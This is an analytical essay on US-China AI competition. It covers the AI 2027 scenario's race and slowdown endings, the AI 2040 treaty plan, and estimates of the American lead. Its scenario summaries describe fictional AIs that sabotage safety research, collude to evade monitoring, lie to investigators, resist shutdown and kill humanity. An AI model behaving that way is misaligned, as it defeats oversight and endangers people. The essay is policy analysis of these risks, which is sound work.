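Finally, the sceptic could sign and later decide to leave. Suppose the countries agree on a payment of 20 points to the sceptic, with payments and costs spread evenly over the five years. Halfway through, the sceptic would still expect 10 points in payments and 5 points in inspection costs, so staying would be worth 5 points to it. Since 5 points is 12.5% of the 40-point prize, it would want to leave if it thought the chance of AGI in the remaining time was above 12.5%. Strong evidence that AGI was close would then make the sceptic want to leave just when the believer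 most needed the agreement, unless the same evidence also made the sceptic afraid.

### The late convert

The sceptic's estimate could change quickly. Suppose it sees a demonstration that would be five times as likely if AGI were close as if it were not. Its estimate should then rise from 10% to 36%, which is almost enough to rule out a deal in the example. A second, independent demonstration of the same strength would raise it to 74%.

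A country that starts to expect AGI only when it is a year behind its rival has missed the years in which it could have built chip factories, protected its nuclear deterrent and negotiated while the rival still needed its consent. It would have to decide quickly whether to begin a crash programme with whatever chips it has, steal the rival's models or sabotage the rival's data centres. A sudden loss of bargaining power makes preventive war attractive, and that loss would also seem greater to a government that had not expected it.

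Persuading Beijing earlier would reduce this danger, but a foreign campaign to do so could easily fail. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) compares AI with climate change, which Chinese policymakers came to take seriously after a turning point in the late 2000s. He argues that they will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority too, rather than a foreign demand. Chinese safety researchers are best placed to persuade them, but have very little independent funding. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that this lack of money holds the field back more than any ideological objection does.

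## What do the race and slowdown branches of AI scenarios show?

The best-known scenario of a race to superintelligence has two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, humanity survives, the Chinese government falls, and a committee of American executives and officials has to decide whether to give up its power. Both endings follow from the same technology, Chinese rival and American lead, and they diverge at one vote in October 2027.

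*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has both a race ending and a slowdown ending. Rodriguez and Cox of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance. In July 2026 much of the same team published a plan for avoiding both endings, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years.

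### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The race ending of AI 2027 was written first, without a particular outcome in mind. The slowdown ending was added, after several attempts, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, while the slowdown ending shows what would have to go right.

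Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power and benchmark results. After that, AI speeds up AI research and the forecast becomes much less certain. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. AI 2027 said this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so what takes about a year in the story might take ten weeks or five years.

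### A warning in the middle of a race

In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leader becomes convinced that AGI matters. He starts to nationalise AI research and pools the country's chips at a site beside a nuclear power plant. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2 from the US company OpenBrain in February 2027. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. American officials consider an arms control treaty but prefer to extend their lead, and China approaches US diplomats without success. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

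Meanwhile, AI takes over OpenBrain's research. The takeoff in the race branch of *AI 2027* lasts nine months:

| Date | What AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | 25 times |
| November 2027 | Far surpass the best human AI researchers | 250 times |
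| December 2027 | Far surpass the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, to a year's progress every week, because they don't have enough chips for their experiments.

OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when an older model adds random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been working to sabotage that research. Tools for inspecting the model's internals also suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking over. Each result could be a false alarm, but together they worry the team, which wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor.

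Someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

Worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on an AI they can't trust. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. At 25 to 50 times the human pace, two months of research produces as much algorithmic progress as humans would make in four to eight years. This speed makes the lead seem too valuable to risk, but also leaves little time to check whether the warning is correct.

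### The race branch

In the race branch, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick changes, and the warning signs disappear although the problem remains. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, and it secretly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 in November 2027. The company relies on older models to monitor it, but two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. DeepCent has fallen further behind, to three months. China's leader now fears that America could overthrow his government, and his experts have made him afraid of losing control of AI. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop when they are winning, and the president agrees.

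Superintelligence arrives in December. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, and in 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public. The economy booms, new medicines appear every week, and the people who predicted disaster look foolish. But Agent-5 and the Chinese AI are both misaligned, and they secretly agree to support each other against humanity. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries give their AIs more control, and by the end of 2028 their special economic zones are making a million robots a month.

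In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. It is a compromise between the two AIs, though the governments believe it will serve both countries. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, so Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown branch

In the slowdown branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies tell contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

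OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without researchers noticing. They learn from its reasoning how to train the next model better. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

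By then DeepCent has caught up. But the president has used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

China fears that this advantage will become insurmountable. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts inspections to prove the other is honest, so they reach no agreement.

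OpenBrain slowly regains its lead. By February 2028 its AI makes algorithmic progress 200 times as fast as people would, while DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. The president rejects a deal and chooses to race until America can defeat China. In April OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, although some of its safety researchers are begging for more time.

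At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that China's AI is probably misaligned, but the Chinese suspect a trick. In July the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space. The American and Chinese AIs design a peace treaty, along with chips that can run only an AI that enforces the treaty, and both governments agree. In 2030 the Chinese government falls after AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress protests. Other countries join a world government under obvious American control. The story leaves open whether the oversight committee gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely.

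### Why does one branch end better?

The majority would switch sides if two of the committee's ten members changed their minds, but the vote alone cannot explain why one branch ends so much better than the other.

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Even this short delay erases OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain is only two months ahead of DeepCent when the slowdown starts, and it needs about three months to build a safe model as capable as Agent-4.

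In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain stays ahead because it gets extra chips. With its original 20% share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had only twice as much as DeepCent. It might then have stayed level with DeepCent or fallen behind, with a misaligned Chinese AI at the frontier. Advocates of racing could cite this branch as evidence for chip controls, since a large advantage in computing power lets a developer be cautious without losing its lead.

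The safety problem also has to be easy enough to solve in about three months. Researchers have to get a capable AI to reason in readable English and use what they read to train a better one. AI 2027 acknowledges that these assumptions are optimistic. If the work had taken a year, OpenBrain would have been ten months behind a rival whose AI was improving many times faster than people could improve it, and OpenBrain's extra chips might not have helped.

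The slowdown works only because Agent-4 fails to stop OpenBrain from shutting it down and because the committee uses its power fairly well. In 2028 the committee gives both American parties the same access to AI, partly out of principle and partly because its members fear a whistleblower. According to AI 2027, the committee could have ended democracy instead.

AI 2027 treats a slower takeoff as possible. If takeoff had lasted five years instead of one, a two-month lead would have been worth much less, and the committee could have spent three months on repairs without much risk. In a ten-week takeoff, DeepCent would barely have begun when OpenBrain finished. Any pause longer than two months would have let DeepCent finish first, unless it paused too.

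Governments do not reach an agreement by themselves in either branch. When the United States is ahead, it turns China down, and when the two are level, neither trusts the other. Superhuman AIs design the only treaties, at a point when people can no longer judge what they are signing. The slowdown branch is therefore a poor test of mutual restraint. In it, OpenBrain acts as a cautious racer would, using its lead to work on safety and then going back to racing.

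### Three American companies a month apart

OpenBrain dominates the original story, but in early 2026 the AI Futures Project noticed that several American companies were competing for first place. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) explores this closer race by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only one month behind. The variant also drops the convenient assumption that Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down. A reader of the LessWrong version pointed to another assumption, that the US government acts competently.

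A closer race makes the original slowdown much harder. If OpenBrain again spent three months building a safe replacement, and its competitors kept their pace, it would end up two months behind both. It would also have proved only that its own AI was dangerous, and each competitor could claim it had used a different training method. To slow down safely, OpenBrain would need its competitors to slow down too, or the government to make them.

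In the original story, the trailing companies accept a merger in return for a place in the combined project. Companies one month behind would have much more to lose and could demand much more. A government that wanted to use the American lead over China to make time for safety work might therefore have to end the race between American companies first.

One possible advantage of the closer race is that three companies could inspect one another's models and OpenBrain would depend less on AI descended from its own. But in both original branches rival AIs make a secret deal, so having several AIs would help only if they were unable or unwilling to work together against people.

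### Plan A: moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which is what the team thinks governments should do. The team stresses that it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Four of the six authors listed in the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* also wrote the 2027 scenario. They expect superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the plan, a US-China treaty delays it until 2040.

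The plan begins with an emergency agreement. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, explains that alarming new AI abilities and fears about jobs increase public demand for action until governments hurriedly agree to a crude deal. Each country declares its data centres and chips, and everyone stops training new models. Inspectors would probably check that the chips are only running existing models, which is simpler than judging which kinds of training are dangerous.

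After long negotiations, training resumes under much stricter rules. All leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. If one country dislikes what another is doing, it can ask for a ban. The governments hold back improvements in algorithms, so most progress comes from using more chips, which are easier for inspectors to count.

The trained models stay private. If anyone could download them, terrorists might remove their safeguards, and a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. The team estimates that without a treaty, AI would go from matching the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. If a secret project had a model that matched those experts, inspectors would have to find the project and governments would have to stop it within about that time.

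Under the treaty, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the treaty collapses, American and Canadian forces move in on the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips to keep the United States from taking them. The reverse happens in Mongolia. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to prevent either country from breaking the treaty and keeping the computing power it built while the treaty was in force.

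The world then spends years with AI of roughly human ability, while researchers learn how to align more powerful systems. Rodriguez and Cox nonetheless describe an economy that roughly doubles every year. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the US government pays everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". People hand control to the AIs once they are confident that the AIs are aligned.

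### How long could inspections work?

Inspections must be ready when the emergency deal begins and keep working until the alignment problem is solved. The team admits that if the technology takes longer to develop than expected, the plan becomes slower, riskier, more frantic and more expensive. This is one reason to start with the simple ban on training.

Hidden chips limit how long inspections can work. An appendix to the 2027 scenario suggests that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power would do AI research about 5% as fast, so a year's work would take 20 years. The team estimates that under Plan A, a country would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with the few chips it could hide.

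That would only just cover the delay from 2030 to 2040. New smuggling would add to the hidden chips, and better algorithms would make those chips more effective. The appendix to the 2027 scenario also warns that a ban on using chips would eventually favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. A longer pause therefore gives more time to cheats as well as to safety researchers.

This problem shapes the team's main alternative, a near-total halt called Plan S. In its best version, governments stop making the leading models more capable, spend several years working out how to proceed safely, and then resume. Plan A instead lets AI become more capable early on, because more capable AI might help with safety research and would leave covert projects further behind.

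The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a treaty would last and how much human-level AI would speed up safety research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers could solve the alignment problem in eight years with human-level AI but would need 15 years with today's models. A ten-year treaty would give them enough time only under Plan A. A 20-year treaty would give them enough time under either plan, and Plan S would avoid the risk of training human-level AI early. The team uses similar reasoning. It thinks Plan A would probably work if governments carried it out well, while Plan S might collapse within about a decade and start another race.

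The team has also sketched less ambitious fallbacks. A supplement on alignment, for example, assumes a "Plan C" in which developers have much less time to spare than under Plan A. If Plan A's treaty broke down early, the world would resume racing, perhaps with many more chips than before. The plan relies on mutual destruction of the data centres to prevent this.

One of the authors, Thomas Larsen, says building those data centres is a good idea only if faster growth in computing power brings large benefits, such as staying ahead of secret projects, and if both inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Otherwise, it would be safer to build fewer. Forethought's criticisms of the plan mostly concern the last condition.

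### Would the United States agree?

In the 2027 scenario, China repeatedly seeks a deal and the United States refuses. Plan A removes this obstacle by assumption. *Introducing Plan A* explains that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that is in their interest.

The team expects China to be willing to agree because in 2029 it will still be well behind in AI and computing power, and will have more to fear as AI improves. The team also expects the leading American AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, since they would gain the most from a race, but it does not try to show how a president would overcome their opposition. The plan is therefore much better evidence about what a treaty would need to contain than about whether the United States would sign one.

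*Introducing Plan A* defends the plan as a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres, or relaxing safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask whether that policy would lead to an outcome at least as good as Plan A's. This is a sensible use for the plan, even if it is unlikely to happen. One commenter on the EA Forum thread doubted that the plan would persuade policymakers, because much of it would strike them as too strange.

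The plan's other weak point is human judgment. In its imagined disasters, inspections often work, but regulators defer too much to companies, officials underestimate the risks of a system they want to approve, or a leader breaks the agreement and dares the world to stop him. Six members of the oversight committee make a similar mistake in the race branch. A treaty might give officials years instead of weeks to consider a warning, but some would still want to believe that everything was fine.

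### Objections to Plan A

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that regulating large data centres would not be enough, because if researchers can still share ideas freely, somebody may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Plan A would do almost the opposite by making companies publish their research.

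One team member replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers, but was open to stricter limits if governments would accept them. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments secretly had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. That is a serious problem for the secrecy proposal, but publishing the algorithm would give everyone else the same ability. Both approaches depend on nobody finding an algorithm that needs only a few chips. Some participants thought such a discovery was unlikely because most algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power.

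Another participant would limit chips more tightly and let algorithms keep improving, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This would avoid building up a vast stock of chips that either side could use if the treaty failed. But progress would then depend more on ideas, which are harder to monitor than hardware.

Others thought a ten-year delay was too short. One of them wanted a much longer pause, to increase human intelligence through biotechnology so that wiser people could make the decisions. The team doubted that most people could benefit from this even in 60 years, and worried that some of those who became smarter would race faster. These doubts matter because governments would need a convincing reason to maintain a longer pause.

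Even if the treaty holds, the handover in 2040 depends on AI systems that can reason well about difficult philosophical questions, such as which values a more powerful successor should have. In a reply on the Alignment Forum version of *AI 2040*, a co-author agreed that this could be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan relies mainly on many people having years to study AI of roughly human ability, in the hope that the extra time will help, but it does not yet include a method for using that time to solve the problem.

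### Scenarios that turn on something else

The two branches of the 2027 scenario assume the same technology but differ in a decision. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, the technology is the main uncertainty. AI progress stalls, and in one of the two endings a last training run restarts it.

In that ending, a committee controlling the leading company could not keep the world safe by itself, because within four months anyone can download an equally capable model from a competitor. Using the lead for safety would give governments only those few months to strengthen their defences. The scenario also suggests that governments race because they expect AI to be decisive, and may stop when that expectation fades. In the 2027 scenario, each new breakthrough strengthens that expectation.

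Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in American policy on chips and the copying of models, which determines whether the lead is 12 to 24 months or only a few. Even a 12-month lead would have given OpenBrain's committee enough time for its three-month repair without taking over other companies' chips. The three sources disagree about what will matter most, so a government that read only one of them would probably be too confident about where the important choice would come.

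### What can a scenario prove?

A detailed scenario can show whether a policy is coherent. The proposal that America "use its lead for safety" leaves open how long the repairs would take, but a detailed scenario has to include a number. In *AI 2027*, the repairs take three months and the lead is two months, so the policy needs something besides the lead. Kokotajlo calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny", a term he discussed on a Lawfare podcast about Plan A.

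Scenarios can also show which decisions have to come early. OpenBrain's committee can slow down safely only because outside experts are available, the government can quickly merge companies, and older models still exist to replace Agent-4. All three have to be in place before the crisis. Plan A likewise needs declared chips and tested inspection methods before governments become frightened enough to sign.

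Readers can learn very little about probability from a scenario. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). Vivid details make a story easier to believe, even though each one adds another way for it to be wrong. An ending can still be likely if many different paths lead to it, but readers can't tell from one story how many there are.

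The authors decided that, after the vote, the quick fixes would fail in one branch and readable reasoning would work in the other, so the story illustrates their belief that slowing down is safer but is not independent evidence for it. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could write a race branch that ends well, and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible could write a slowdown branch that ends in extinction.

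From late 2027 onwards, the main characters in AI 2027 are AIs more capable than people. AI 2027 compares predicting their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still guesses at specific moves, because saying only that the AI would find a way to win would have given critics nothing to examine. This is a good reason to write the later chapters, but not to rely on them as a forecast.

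Critics have worried that a story about an inevitable race could help cause one. The team replies that it hopes the events never happen and that it was not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy by mixing prediction with recommendation. It thinks slowing down is better than racing at that point in the story, but it does not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown branch. Readers may still take away the rivalry and ignore the warning.

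Critics most often object to the scenario's dates. The team replies that 2027 was its most likely year, and that its median forecasts were already later when it published the scenario. In July 2025 it pushed its median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders another year and a half later, and it has since corrected a mistake in one of its graphs. The committee would still face its dilemma if the dates slipped by a year or two, though a different lead or a much slower takeoff might remove it.

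Some of the team's predictions for 2026 can now be checked. In its story, China pools its chips and researchers in one national project, and one American company is far ahead of the others. By late 2026, China had shown little sign of doing this, and several American companies were close together. The team was closer on AI's contribution to research. In the story, AI doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by the start of 2027. METR's rough estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is similar, although it covers more than algorithms. So far the story has been more accurate about the technology than about how companies and governments would respond to it, and the two endings depend mostly on that response.

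## What can the leader do while the speed of progress is uncertain?

A leader that doesn't know how fast takeoff will be could stay ahead for now and slow down only when AI becomes dangerous. It would then use its lead to do safety work when it matters most. OpenBrain tries this in the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, but its two-month lead is too short for three months of repairs. The best American models are probably four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so American companies could pause for about that long without losing their lead to China if they all stopped together. A company that paused alone would have much less time before an American competitor overtook it.

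### How quickly does slowing down use up a lead?

A leader that runs at half speed for 12 months makes six months of progress. If its rival keeps going at full speed, the leader loses six months of its lead. In general:

lead lost = (rival's pace − leader's pace) × months of slowing

If copying raised the rival's pace to 1.25 times normal, a leader working at half speed for 12 months would lose nine months of its lead instead of six, and a six-month lead would be gone after eight months. Theft could end the lead much faster. If the rival stole the leader's newest model, the leader would be ahead only by the time the rival needed to get it running.

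Copying becomes less useful as the rival catches up, because there is less left to copy. A rival that could progress at only 70% of the normal pace on its own would eventually overtake a leader moving at 50%, but not one moving at 80%. The leader might therefore be able to sustain a mild slowdown for much longer than the formula suggests.

The faster the takeoff, the more a given lead can stretch it. Suppose the rival would reach superintelligence six months after the leader if both went at full speed. The leader could then take six months longer over the journey from AGI to superintelligence and still arrive no later than its rival:

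| Takeoff at full speed | Takeoff if the leader spends all six months | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 4 times as long |
| 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 times as long |
| 5 years | 5.5 years | 1.1 times as long |

The two months in the first row are the AI Futures Project's estimate for a takeoff without a treaty.

A fast takeoff also makes each month of lead worth more to a leader that wants to dominate. If capability doubles every month, giving up one month of lead halves the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's. If capability doubles every two years, the ratio falls by only 3%. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that every month of lead will matter for safety too, because the risks are greatest in a tight race. But the leader can't use the same month both to extend its advantage and to make repairs, and a fast takeoff raises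 the value of both uses.

### How far ahead are American models?

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leading side had a model as good as the trailing side's best. The research group Epoch AI makes this comparison with its Capabilities Index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

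Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones on average, or eight points on the index. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

The lag in months seems to have shrunk more than the gap in capability. In late 2025, Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 on the index, nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. This is only a rough check because the two comparisons cover different groups of models. But it fits Kokotajlo's point that a fixed lead in ideas amounts to fewer months when everyone speeds up. If that continues, the leader will have less time to use when that time is most valuable.

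*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking ability. It puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

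Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields, put it about eight months behind, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

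Some measures of a lead cannot be converted into months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark in autumn 2026 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. That 3% gap could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain.

The trend is even harder to judge than the gap. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate a gap of 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's doubling times as 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the gap would disappear by about the middle of 2027. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months,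 because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies had improved their defences against distillation. The nine months is a guess, since the article applies Barry's estimate for hacking to AI in general. Still, the measures it describes could lengthen the American lead without making American AI advance faster.

The table shows how long the United States could slow down before losing its whole lead. The last column covers the case where copying makes China 25% faster.

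| Estimate | Lead | Complete pause | Half speed | Half speed, China 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed models in 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 11 months |

These estimates compare models that testers can use. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. The lag also doesn't measure how long China would need to reach today's American level without American models to copy. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with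 US* (2026). If the agencies are right, China might need considerably longer than the lag to reach that level on its own.

### Would safety rules use up the lead?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the safety rules under discussion would barely reduce the American lead. He equates America's tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. The California and New York laws he discusses mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

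He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him the total would be nearer 1% of training costs once he included delays, staff and complexity. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The tenfold advantage would then fall to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

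Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling, and only 1.7 times as much if it also sold China advanced chips. By the same conversion, the drop from ten to 1.7 would shorten the US lead by about nine to 18 months. Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead, because tighter security at data centres would keep out Chinese spies, and tracking where chips go would make smuggling harder.

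David Sacks drew the opposite lesson when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that he argued the United States cannot risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. The measured gap between American and Chinese models does suggest that Alexander overestimates the American lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind.

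But the rules don't cost more when the lead is smaller. Even if a tenfold advantage gave the leader only a six-month lead, a 2% increase in costs would shorten that lead by less than two days.

Delay is a better objection. A rule that held back every new model for a month would delay sales and military use by a month however cheap the tests were, though researchers could keep working on the next model. Alexander also concedes that ten rules, each adding 10% to the cost of training, could decide a close race. Together they would double that cost, which by his conversion would take about four to seven months off the lead, as much as most estimates of the whole lead. His figures make a good case for the rules he discusses, but they don't show that the United States could keep its lead at half speed.

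### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and made a pause depend on having a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition is reasonable because if a company is level with its competitors and stops alone, one of them will take the lead, perhaps a less careful one. But a company's lead is usually much shorter than its country's. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year, and that no later model has stayed on top for much more than three months. A company can replace its own best model, so its lead may last longer than any one model's. Still, if "significant" meant six months, companies might almost never meet the condition.

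If every company adopted the same policy, none would pause while the race was close, which is when they are most likely to neglect safety. Each company would also have to estimate its lead without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. It would lose money by stopping, so it would have a reason to keep concluding that its lead was too small.

The four to eight months by which American models lead Chinese ones are therefore of little use to a company acting alone. To spend that time on safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the government made them.

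### When should the leader slow down?

The leader can slow down too early as well as too late. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI will become dangerous after another six months of work at full speed. If the leader drops to half speed now, it will reach that point in 12 months, at the same time as a rival working at full speed. If it waits, it will reach that point with its six-month lead intact and can use that time to slow down, provided that it recognises the danger in time.

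The leader may not be able to resolve this uncertainty quickly. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a durable first-mover advantage. A real assessment may be slow and imprecise, like METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic. If capability doubled every month, AI would become almost six times as capable during a review that long.

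The leader could choose a level of capability in advance as a warning sign, low enough to leave time to confirm it. If confirmation takes three months and the leader expects capability to double every month, it should set the warning at an eighth of the capability it fears. But if capability turns out to double only every two years, the warning will come six years before the danger. A leader that responded by slowing down would use up its lead long before then. The leader therefore needs some idea of takeoff speed to choose the right warning sign.

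The people in charge also lose power by slowing down. The head of the leading company has the most influence over investors and governments while the company is ahead, and a president who orders a pause gives up a military advantage when it is growing fastest. The leader's promise to slow down later may therefore not reassure its rivals. Like a rising power in Fearon's theory of war, the leader will have more reason to break its promise once it is stronger.

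A real slowdown might not reassure rivals either, because they could suspect that the leader had already built AGI and was hiding it. In a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the ambiguous approach to AGI the most dangerous period, and slowing down near the threshold would prolong it.

### Preparing for either speed

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy avoids part of the timing problem, because the United States could begin strengthening its defences without knowing when AGI will arrive. Frelinger and Mueller want the government to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

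A lead helps this strategy even if the leader never slows down. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview this way. But a lag of four to seven months leaves very little time to do the same for every hospital and power company.

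Slow progress would suit the strategy because defences would have time to improve. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers a future of ordinary AI accidents and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

Fast progress is a bigger problem. An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. Defences built against one generation of AI could then fail against the next, and riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. The post also warns that the work would take chips and engineers away from AI development, and that China might mistake it for preparation for a breakout. These objections are reasonable, but the first applies to any country that falls behind in a fast takeoff, whatever its strategy.

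| Strategy | If progress proves fast | If progress proves slow |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | The leader gets the largest advantage and the least time to find faults. | Rivals copy most advances, so the leader has cut corners on safety for a modest gain. |
| Slow down now | The lead may be gone before AI becomes dangerous. | Rivals catch up, but being level with them is tolerable. |
| Stay ahead, then slow down | Even a few months can multiply the time for safety work, if the leader recognises the danger and is willing to slow down. | The lead adds little to a takeoff that already lasts years. |
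| Rideout | Defences limit the damage from attacks but may become obsolete, and the leader can still lose control of its own AI. | Defences have time to mature and stay useful. |

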